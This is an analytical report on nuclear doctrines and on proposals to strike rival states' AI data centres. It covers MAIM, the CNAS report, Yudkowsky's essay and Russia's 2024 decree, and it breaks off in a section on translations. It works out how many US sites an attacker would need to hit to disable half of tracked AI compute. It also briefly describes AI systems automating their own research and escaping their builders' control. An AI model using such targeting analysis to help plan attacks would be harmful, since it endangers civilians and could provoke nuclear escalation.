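# Nuclear doctrines and attacks on AI infrastructure: whether a strike on data centres could meet the declared conditions for nuclear use

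## What nuclear doctrines declare, and the attacks tested against them

A nuclear doctrine is a state's account of what its nuclear weapons are for and when its leaders might use them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All five publish parts of their doctrines, which other governments read closely because a few words can indicate when a conventional war might turn nuclear.

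Training and running advanced AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and a power supply to run them. People in the field call all of this compute. Analysts now discuss strikes on a rival's compute as a way to halt its AI projects, and in 2026 attackers hit data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. The public texts of Russia, China and the United States do not name data centres or AI among their conditions for nuclear use. Whether a strike on data centres could meet those conditions depends on much more general wording: critical threats to sovereignty in Russia's 2024 doctrine, China's no-first-use pledge, and extreme circumstances and vital interests in the American doctrine.

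### Declaratory policy

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons, as distinct from its secret war plans. Governments publish it partly because deterrence requires adversaries to have some idea of what to avoid. Allies also want assurance that they are protected, as do states without nuclear weapons that they are not targets. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed an action plan under which the nuclear-weapon states report on their policies. China's government, which does not publish its warhead numbers, has argued that transparency about intentions and policies has the most practical value.

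These declarations do not promise retaliation. The British government, for instance, says it "would consider" using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. This limits when a prime minister would consider nuclear use but does not commit them to it if those circumstances arise. An attack crosses a threshold when it meets a state's declared conditions, and whoever is in office then decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

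A declaration does not reveal the war plan either. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, yet Warsaw Pact exercise papers found in East German archives after reunification included nuclear strikes early in a European war. Outsiders cannot check such a pledge against secret plans. Declarations still provide a baseline: officials have to explain any departure from it, and allies plan around it. Governments occasionally back their declarations with physical arrangements, as Britain does by keeping its patrolling submarines at several days' notice to fire.

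### The main forms

The strictest nuclear doctrine is no first use, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only after being attacked with them. China is the standard example. It made the pledge "at any time and under any circumstances" in its 2019 defence white paper, reprinted in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a collection of official statements by the five nuclear-weapon states. It renewed the commitment in November 2025. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack on a data centre, but analysts disagree about whether it has unwritten exceptions.

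Under a sole-purpose policy, a government declares that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack or respond to one. This is close to no first use but does not explicitly rule out firing first, so a government could argue that destroying an enemy's missiles minutes before launch served that purpose. Joe Biden backed sole purpose as a candidate in 2020, but his administration considered and rejected it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, citing rivals' non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage.

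France, by contrast, is deliberately ambiguous about when it would use nuclear weapons. It says that its deterrent protects its vital interests against aggression by any state, "regardless of its source or form, whether nuclear or otherwise", but declines to say what those interests are. "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be," President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026. The ambiguity is meant to keep an attacker from safely doing anything just short of a known line, but it also means that an attacker may cross the line without meaning to.

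The European Leadership Network (2026), a think tank, describes negative security assurances as guarantees by nuclear-weapon states not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against states that have none. China gives this assurance unconditionally. Such assurances don't apply to a clash between the United States, Russia and China, but they matter when the attacker has no nuclear weapons, as was true of both Ukraine and Iran when they struck data centres in 2026.

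These forms combine. China has both a no-first-use pledge and an assurance; Britain has ambiguity and an assurance with conditions attached.

### Britain's reservation about emerging technologies

One of those British conditions mentions technology, which is rare in a declared nuclear policy. In its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), a document for NPT members, the UK government promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, unless that state is in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations. It reserved the right to review the promise if the future threat of weapons of mass destruction, "or emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", makes this necessary. The technology wording dates from the government's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy.

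The reservation changes nothing for Russia and China, because the assurance it qualifies never covered nuclear-weapon states. It also concerns technology as a danger to Britain, not as British property to be protected. A conventional missile that destroyed a data centre in Slough would therefore not engage the clause, though an AI-run cyberattack that killed on the scale of a chemical weapon might. Even then, the government has kept only the right to reconsider its promise to non-nuclear states. If it withdrew that promise, any nuclear use would still have to meet the separate condition of extreme self-defence.

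The government published the final report on 26 February 2026, but the wording quoted here comes from the 2025 draft. That day the Foreign Office minister Doughty (2026) told Parliament that advances in disruptive technologies were among the developments that had sharpened nuclear risks. In an August 2026 booklet, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, the government restated its deliberate ambiguity and the line about extreme circumstances, but left out both the assurance and the reservation. The omissions are weak evidence of a policy change, because the government describes the booklet as a summary guide.

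### The Shenzhen declaration

Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters called the declaration symbolic (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The three leaders also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they set no time frame and made no commitment to cut arsenals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, welcomed the reaffirmation but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

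The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, as Croucher (2026) points out in the commentary *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The five nuclear-weapon states also issued it jointly in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. It is compatible with very different doctrines. The French government, for example, quotes it in a 2025 strategy document that also keeps open a nuclear response to non-nuclear aggression. A leader can therefore repeat the sentence and keep every existing condition for nuclear use, as Trump, Xi and Putin did in Shenzhen. Their declaration does not mention AI, and its other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials.

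The promised dialogue could matter more. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller, but it has been more willing to discuss doctrine. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the five powers made doctrines the focus of their regular meetings while China was chair and continued to discuss them under Britain. Talks about doctrine would be the natural place to ask what a government thinks about attacks on compute.

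### Four attacks

General wording is hard to judge in the abstract, so it helps to hold each doctrine against the same few attacks.

Covert sabotage is a cyberattack or secret physical act that disables a data centre or spoils a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. The victim may not know who did it, and may not realise at first that the damage was deliberate. A limited strike is an open conventional attack on one to three data centres. A nationwide strike is a massed conventional attack on most of a state's large AI sites and their power supply. A shared-site strike hits a data centre that also serves nuclear forces or stands beside them. Even a strike on one building could meet a declared condition for nuclear use if the victim believes it is losing its ability to detect an attack or order a launch.

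The best public figures on scale come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November 2026 its data covered 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Their computing hardware had a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads included. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The five largest sites are all American. The table gives their computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

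| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average.

Much less information is public about the people inside. An operating data centre has roughly a few dozen to a few hundred staff, while a campus under construction can have thousands of builders. Several of the largest sites are operating while still under construction. Epoch AI projects in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that New Carlisle's capacity will nearly double, to 1,925 MW, by 2028. The death toll from a strike there could depend more on the construction schedule and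 the time of day than on the number of servers destroyed.

### How many sites a nationwide strike would have to hit

An attacker would have to disable about 7,850 MW to knock out half of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks. The five sites in the table supply 4,419 MW, or 28% of the total, so the attacker would also have to disable 3,431 MW at other sites.

None of the other 94 sites exceeds 636 MW, the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, so covering the remaining 3,431 MW takes at least six more sites, for a total of 11. Those 94 sites share 11,281 MW, an average of 120 MW each. An attacker working down from the largest would average at least that much per site, and so would need at most 29 more, for a total of 34. Half of the tracked capacity is therefore at between 11 and 34 sites. The same method gives 18 to 73 sites for four-fifths of the capacity.

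These figures count sites, and an attacker would need more weapons than there are sites, because Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre and a nationwide strike by definition includes the power supply. The list is also incomplete. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). However, a few of the 99 sites are abroad, in Malaysia for example, which slightly reduces the number of targets. The power figures are estimates, within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and they quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, 300 MW less than the later table. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months.

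Still, the sum is good enough to show roughly what a nationwide strike would involve. Texas has 15 of the tracked sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. An attacker would be sending dozens of missiles or more into the American interior, and US officials would be very unlikely to see that as a dispute about AI. A limited strike would be different politically, but its effect on compute might be closer to that of a nationwide strike than the name suggests. The three largest sites make up a fifth of tracked power, and as few as eight more could bring the total to half.

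Nobody can do this calculation properly for China. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September data were Chinese. *The Build-out*, by the research group Globaia, attributes the low count to the limits of public sources rather than to where the compute is. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese site Epoch AI has studied most closely, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

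### Three questions

Each combination of doctrine and attack raises three questions. Does the text permit nuclear use? Would the state probably use nuclear weapons? Could the attacker know the answer in advance? People often confuse these questions, usually by finding a clause that could cover an attack and treating it as a prediction that the state would use nuclear weapons.

France, which is outside the main comparison, shows how far what a doctrine permits can differ from what a state is likely to do. Suppose a hostile state destroyed a large French AI campus with cruise missiles and killed forty people. The French doctrine covers aggression in any form, so it would permit a nuclear response if the president judged that the attack touched vital interests. Such a response would still be very unlikely. The French government confines nuclear use to extreme circumstances of self-defence, and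 it maintains conventional forces partly to meet lesser attacks without using nuclear weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though nuclear-armed states have suffered many conventional attacks in that time.

The attacker could not have been sure of that beforehand, and French policy depends on this doubt. The policy also provides for an adversary that attacks after having "misjudged the nature of" France's vital interests. The president may then order a single nuclear warning strike, which France says it would not repeat.

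## Proposals to strike a rival's data centres, and what they say about nuclear risk

The idea of bombing a data centre to stop an AI project reached a wide public in March 2023, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Time* as a way to enforce a treaty. Two years later Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of great-power deterrence based on sabotaging AI projects, with missiles as a late resort. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urged the US government to rehearse how it might stop China from developing human-level AI. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence, Hendrycks and his co-authors want no single state to monopolise it, and Stokes worries that China will reach human-level AI first. A government whose data centre had been attacked might have trouble telling which of these motives lay behind the strike.

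### Why rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. They call this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

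Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might gain "subnuclear dominance", the power to overwhelm rivals with cyberweapons or drones while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" and defeat the deterrents too, by tracking submarines through a "transparent ocean", finding mobile missile launchers, or building an effective missile defence.

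Either advantage could arrive quickly. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year, and a rival that waited to see the results might not have time to respond. The paper also predicts that a state running a recursion at full speed would lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. So a rival has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the builder to stay in control.

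The paper cites two precedents for proposals to strike a rival's data centres. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the precedents are better evidence that people consider preventive strikes than that governments carry them out.

Under MAIM, one reason for a state to attack is thus to protect its own nuclear deterrent. The proposal gives much less detail about what the victim might do with its own nuclear weapons.

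### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures as an escalation ladder, from least to most aggressive. The right-hand column matches each step to the closest of the four attacks defined earlier.

| Step | Examples | Nearest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Covert sabotage |
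| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | Covert sabotage, though the victim can now see it |
| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants | Limited strike |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centres, threats to other assets | Nationwide strike |

The authors think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They expect insiders and hackers to carry out most of the sabotage, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck.

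Missiles are the fallback in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) if quieter methods fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as a standard build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it. The paper concludes that MAIM is already the default, so a state that races for a monopoly should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete.

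Every step on this ladder is an action by the attacker. The paper does not list the victim's possible responses, and the ladder has no step at which anyone uses a nuclear weapon and no separate entry for a data centre that also serves nuclear forces. The paper does treat escalation in general as a serious risk. According to the paper, a US crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in "extreme escalation", and its worst foreseeable outcome would be human extinction.

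They also say that MAIM would exist alongside mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear reply. Fear of nuclear war might deter a victim from retaliating over a burnt-out data centre, but it might equally deter the attacker from striking.

### The proposed safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that the standoff would stay peaceful by itself, so they want AI powers to explain the escalation ladder to one another. That way, no government would mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a larger war. This works better for open attacks than for secret ones. A government can announce in general that it is prepared to sabotage dangerous projects, but admitting to a particular secret operation ruins it. Even a victim that understands exactly which step its rival has taken may refuse to tolerate it.

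Another safeguard is to build large data centres in remote areas, just as the superpowers placed missile silos far from cities. A strike would then kill fewer people and put less pressure on a leader to hit back hard. But a low death toll would not in itself keep an attack below a declared threshold, since wording about sovereignty or vital interests does not depend on the number of dead. If governments look for empty land for both data centres and silos, some data centres could also end up near nuclear forces, and a limited strike could become a shared-site strike.

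The authors also propose inspections, which would help a rival tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. More speculatively, they suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting. These systems would examine code on site and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits, without revealing trade secrets.

MAIM's last major safeguard is to keep data centres vulnerable. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Military planners will probably want the opposite. *Data Center Warfare*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, planners will have to consider how to defend them against sabotage, cyberattack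 and conventional strikes. Under MAIM, a government that hardened its data centres to protect its economy could look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

### What the CNAS report recommends

Stokes is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His paper *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match humans on a wide variety of tasks, would change the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive, but imagines a world in which it is imminent or already exists. He doubts that it would bring automatic dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

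None of the report's nine recommendations is to strike data centres. The relevant one is to run a "scenario exercise" exploring the circumstances in which Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI, and how it might do so. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with China.

Stokes treats strikes as one possible form of intervention. "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," he writes, in a line quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He suggests that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he describes bombing as a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. At an online event on 3 September, he said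 that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify such measures. He acknowledges that strikes could lead to a general war.

Stokes proposes that the government prepare to decide whether to intervene, with strikes among the options, but headlines made the proposal sound firmer. *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy proposal", 2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, presented it as a call for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, with a summary written by AI and a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

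That difference is real, but it may look smaller from Beijing than from Washington. Officials who run an exercise and decide which buildings to hit, and with which weapons, have done much of the work of planning a strike. Chinese intelligence officers who learned of the exercise would have little reason to treat it as an academic study.

### Chinese reactions

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the report. The nearest official statement came on 14 September, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about American AI companies that describe Chinese AI as a threat. He said that spreading such narratives serves nobody's interests, according to China.com's *Foreign Ministry: Spreading AI Threat Narratives Is in No Party's Interest* (2026). He was not asked about strikes. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media equated the idea with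 terrorism, but names no outlet. The overseas Chinese news site Huaqiao condemned the report in *Utterly Reckless* (2026), but noted that a think tank does not make US policy.

The most detailed reply came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, who said he was writing as a private citizen. Hu (2026), in *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centres, China Should Hit Back at Its Homeland*, argues that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against US bases and American data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggests hitting the targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental ballistic missiles, which he thinks China can easily afford at a few hundred million yuan each. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads as soon as possible, as the "final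 card" behind its conventional forces.

On its face, Hu's plan is compatible with no first use, because China would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. It would still be extremely dangerous, because radars and satellites can track a missile but cannot show whether its warhead is nuclear. American commanders would have only minutes to judge what an approaching missile carried. A conventional exchange over data centres could therefore cause a nuclear crisis even though neither side's declared policy called for one.

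Hu also says that officials in both countries avoid discussing such showdowns in public. If he is right, an attacker can learn very little from Beijing's silence. Hu's essay is evidence that some prominent Chinese commentators would demand retaliation on American soil, but it does not show what China's leaders would order.

### Yudkowsky's case for accepting nuclear risk

Most writers on the subject treat the risk of nuclear escalation as a reason to hold back, but Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that it can be worth taking. His 2023 essay called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted the agreement's nuclear-armed members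 to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a nuclear exchange, and that they would accept some risk of an exchange to stop large training runs.

The strike he had in mind was conventional, so the nuclear risk comes from how the target might respond. He argues that this risk is worth accepting because some people would survive a nuclear war, whereas he believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

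To take invented numbers, suppose a strike has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear exchange that would kill half of humanity. The expected loss is then 5% of the people alive. Counting only people alive today, someone should favour the strike if they think it would lower the probability of human extinction by more than five percentage points, and oppose it if they think the reduction would be smaller. Including future generations strengthens the case for the strike, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

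The dispute is therefore mainly about that reduction, which depends on how likely the project was to succeed, how likely its AI was to kill everyone, and whether bombing would prevent this or only postpone it. A missile destroys chips, but researchers keep their knowledge and may have copies of the model elsewhere. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends heavily on his confidence that superintelligence would be lethal, so readers who do not share that confidence can reject it even if they accept every other step.

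Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support using force if diplomacy fails, even if the target government threatens to respond with nuclear weapons. MIRI has also drafted a treaty with a clause on protective action against states trying to build superintelligence.

Unlike a MAIM attack, such an attack under a treaty would enforce a rule announced beforehand that also binds the enforcers. That might make it easier to see as enforcement rather than conquest, but a nuclear-armed state that never signed the treaty would have no obligation to see it that way.

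### Whether the threat would work

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) treats MAIM as a forecast of how great powers will behave and breaks it into separate claims. This is helpful because deterrence requires three conditions to hold together. The rival must believe that losing the race threatens its survival, it must be willing and able to attack, and the leading state must back down when threatened. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%.

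One worry is where to draw the red line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no single improvement obviously justifies a missile strike. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, made this point against MAIM in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Stokes concedes something similar when he writes that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable".

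Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that governments could agree on a line in advance, and intelligence recursion is the obvious candidate in their theory. That would help, but research can be handed over to AI by degrees. Two governments could agree to ban full automation and then disagree about whether the ban covers a laboratory where people still approve each experiment.

Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can tell who has crossed it. A data centre can be used to train a dangerous model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and satellite images of its roof look the same in both. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, raised this problem in response to Stokes, calling it "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres for what they might or might not do in future.

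Proponents have a better answer on this point. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage against AI companies is fairly easy and say that, at most of them, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Inspections could supply the remaining information. CNAS likewise recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. But none of these methods gives certainty, and a state would need much stronger evidence to justify bombing a nuclear power than to justify stealing a file.

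The hardest problem for MAIM is making the threat credible. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on threats to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a threat to attack first, over a project that has not yet hurt anyone. The target would still have its entire nuclear arsenal after the strike, so its leaders may reasonably doubt that a rival would risk its own cities over an estimate of what their next model could do.

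Proponents reply that attackers can stay on the lower steps. A government may well be prepared to corrupt a training run because it expects little retaliation. They add that the higher steps become believable when a state thinks its survival is at stake. Both replies have some force, but hacking, the more credible threat, is less certain to stop a well-funded project, which can repair the damage and start again. Missiles are more certain to destroy the hardware, but the attacker has to be willing to start a war. The theory works best if hacking alone can reliably stop a project, which Hendrycks and colleagues assert more confidently than their argument supports.

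### A nuclear threshold without a doctrine

Hendrycks and colleagues set out their theory of deterrence without quoting any government's declared conditions for nuclear use. Yudkowsky's essay and Stokes's summary and recommendations do not quote any either. Hartung's warning rests on both countries having nuclear weapons, not on anything either has declared about using them.

Each proposal assumes a threshold instead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect escalation to stay manageable if everyone understands the steps involved and the damage falls mainly on AI projects. Stokes draws the important line between cyberattack and bombing, but the line concerns US-Chinese relations, not the conditions for nuclear use. Hu proposes a declaration of war as the threshold and does not mention China's no-first-use pledge. Yudkowsky comes closest to dealing with declaratory policy, since he asks nuclear powers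 to issue a new declaration about their priorities. But the attackers would be declaring what they were prepared to risk, and the state they had bombed would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

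## Russia's 2024 doctrine and its clause on critical threats to sovereignty

Vladimir Putin signed Russia's current nuclear policy, usually called the nuclear doctrine, on 19 November 2024 as presidential decree number 991. It replaced a 2020 version and has 26 short paragraphs. Paragraphs 9 to 11 describe whom Russia wants to deter, paragraph 15 lists military dangers, paragraphs 18 and 19 set out the conditions for nuclear use, and paragraph 20 leaves the decision to the president. The decree does not mention computing or AI.

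Paragraph 7 makes the decree binding on all federal bodies involved in nuclear deterrence, which gives it more weight than a speech. But the decree does not oblige Putin to use nuclear weapons. In paragraph 18 Russia only "reserves the right" to use them, and paragraph 5 describes their use as an extreme measure forced on Russia by others.

### From the state's existence to its sovereignty

Under the 2020 version of its doctrine, Russia could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 version requires "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity", where "their" refers to Russia and Belarus. *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) concludes that the change appears to lower the threshold.

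On paper, the new condition is clearly easier to meet than a threat to the state's existence, because a state can lose a province, or control over some of its affairs, and go on existing. *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024. Losing Kursk would not come close to ending the Russian state, but it would violate Russia's territorial integrity, and so it could meet the new condition. Because the clause joins sovereignty and territorial integrity with "(or)", a critical threat to sovereignty is enough even if nobody takes any land.

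The change may be smaller in practice. Russia kept its nuclear-use policies secret until 2020, but Grajewski cites a Russian Security Council source who said the main condition in the secret 2010 version was the threat of losing sovereignty and territorial integrity. If that is right, Russian planners had treated a threat to sovereignty as a condition for nuclear use for years while the public documents referred to the state's existence, and the 2024 decree brought the public wording closer to the secret policy.

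The older threshold still appears in Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine, a broader document about all its armed forces, which reserves nuclear use in a conventional war for threats to the state's very existence. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, still treats that doctrine as current in *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026). Russia therefore has two public documents with different thresholds. A Russian official who wanted to justify nuclear use would presumably cite the 2024 decree, which is newer and deals specifically with nuclear weapons.

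### Who counts as an attacker

Paragraph 9 covers states and alliances that regard Russia as a potential adversary and have weapons of mass destruction or strong conventional forces. It also covers states that lend their territory, airspace, waters or resources to an attack on Russia. Under paragraph 10, Russia treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance. Under paragraph 11, it treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the participation or support of a nuclear state as a joint attack by both.

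If Poland fired cruise missiles at a data centre outside Moscow and used American satellite data to aim them, Russia could hold the United States responsible as a joint attacker under paragraph 11, and the whole of NATO under paragraph 10. If the missiles came from an airfield in Finland, paragraph 9 would cover Finland as well.

Liang and Mutalov (2024), in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, point out that the language about joint attacks closely follows an exception in the negative security assurance that Russia gave in 1995. Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT unless they attacked in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. A non-nuclear country that bombs a Russian data centre with a nuclear power's help therefore cannot rely on the promise.

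These paragraphs determine whom Russia would blame for an attack, not whether it may use nuclear weapons. The Russian news site Pronedra likewise notes in *Russia Widened the Conditions of Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) that the joint-attack clause deals with other states' part in an act of aggression, while the conditions for nuclear use are in a different part of the decree. A joint attack that destroyed a single building would still have to meet one of those conditions.

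### Dangers, and data centres powered by reactors

Paragraph 15 lists ten military dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise, including missile defences near Russia, large exercises close to its borders and attempts to cut off part of its territory. The decree describes these as conditions that might develop into a threat of aggression if the situation changes. They are not triggers for nuclear use, though readers often take them that way. Nuclear use would still require an attack that meets the conditions in paragraph 18 or 19.

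Pyotr Topychkanov, a specialist at a Moscow research institute, reads the decree's list of dangers in the same way. Soon after the decree was published, he and five other Russian experts discussed it for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank (Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues). Topychkanov notes there that the dangers are not in themselves a reason to use nuclear weapons. He suggests the list may be a signal to the West about what could lead to escalation.

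Two of the ten dangers matter for data centres. Item (b) includes a potential adversary's possession of precision missiles, hypersonic weapons and attack drones, which are the weapons most likely to hit a data centre.

Item (h), added in 2024, concerns attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities that could cause technological, ecological or social disasters. Oleg Krivolapov, another of the six, takes these to be nuclear power stations, hydroelectric dams and similar sites. The item could therefore apply to a data centre powered by a reactor next door.

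Whether item (h) applies depends on what the attacker aims at. The item refers to actions "aimed at" the hazardous facility, so a missile meant for the server halls would fall outside its literal terms, even if it went astray and hit the reactor. The nationwide strike defined earlier also targets the power supply, and bombing the reactor itself would meet item (h)'s description. Destroying the transmission lines instead would be safer but still risky, because a reactor cut off from the grid depends on backup power to keep its fuel cool.

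Even a direct hit on a reactor would not permit nuclear use under paragraph 15, but it would greatly strengthen the case under paragraph 18. If fallout forced the government to evacuate a city or abandon a district, Russian officials could argue that a conventional attack had critically threatened the country's territorial integrity. An attacker who wants to stay below Russia's nuclear threshold therefore has a strong reason to avoid hitting the reactor, regardless of what it does to the computers.

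### The conditions for nuclear use

In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack with weapons of mass destruction or after conventional aggression that creates a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Paragraph 19 lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. The table applies them to open conventional attacks on Russian data centres.

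| Condition in paragraph 19 | What it depends on | Limited strike | Nationwide strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies | Weapon | Met if the attacker uses ballistic missiles | Met if the attacker uses ballistic missiles |
| (b) Use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Weapon | Not met | Not met |
| (c) Action against critical sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | The target's function | Not met by an ordinary data centre | Possible if nuclear forces share its power or communications |
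| (d) Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity | Effect | Very hard to argue | Arguable |
| (e) Reliable data that massed aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and crossed the border | Weapon and scale | Depends on the size of the raid | Met if the weapons come from abroad |

Conditions (b) and (d) repeat the two cases in paragraph 18. Conditions (a), (c) and (e) have no counterpart there, and the decree does not explain how they relate to it. They could be separate grounds for nuclear use, in which case a large conventional raid on data centres would meet the declared conditions as soon as it crossed the border. Or they could be ways of recognising early that a catastrophic attack is under way, since a government that waits for proof may lose its missiles first. In that case, Russia would also have to believe that the raid endangered its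 nuclear forces, its leadership or the state.

### What the translations change

Readers checking these clauses in English will probably use one of two translations, which differ in ways that affect how the clauses apply to data centres. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the official translation. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) is an informal translation by scholars at the US Naval War College and includes the Russian text.

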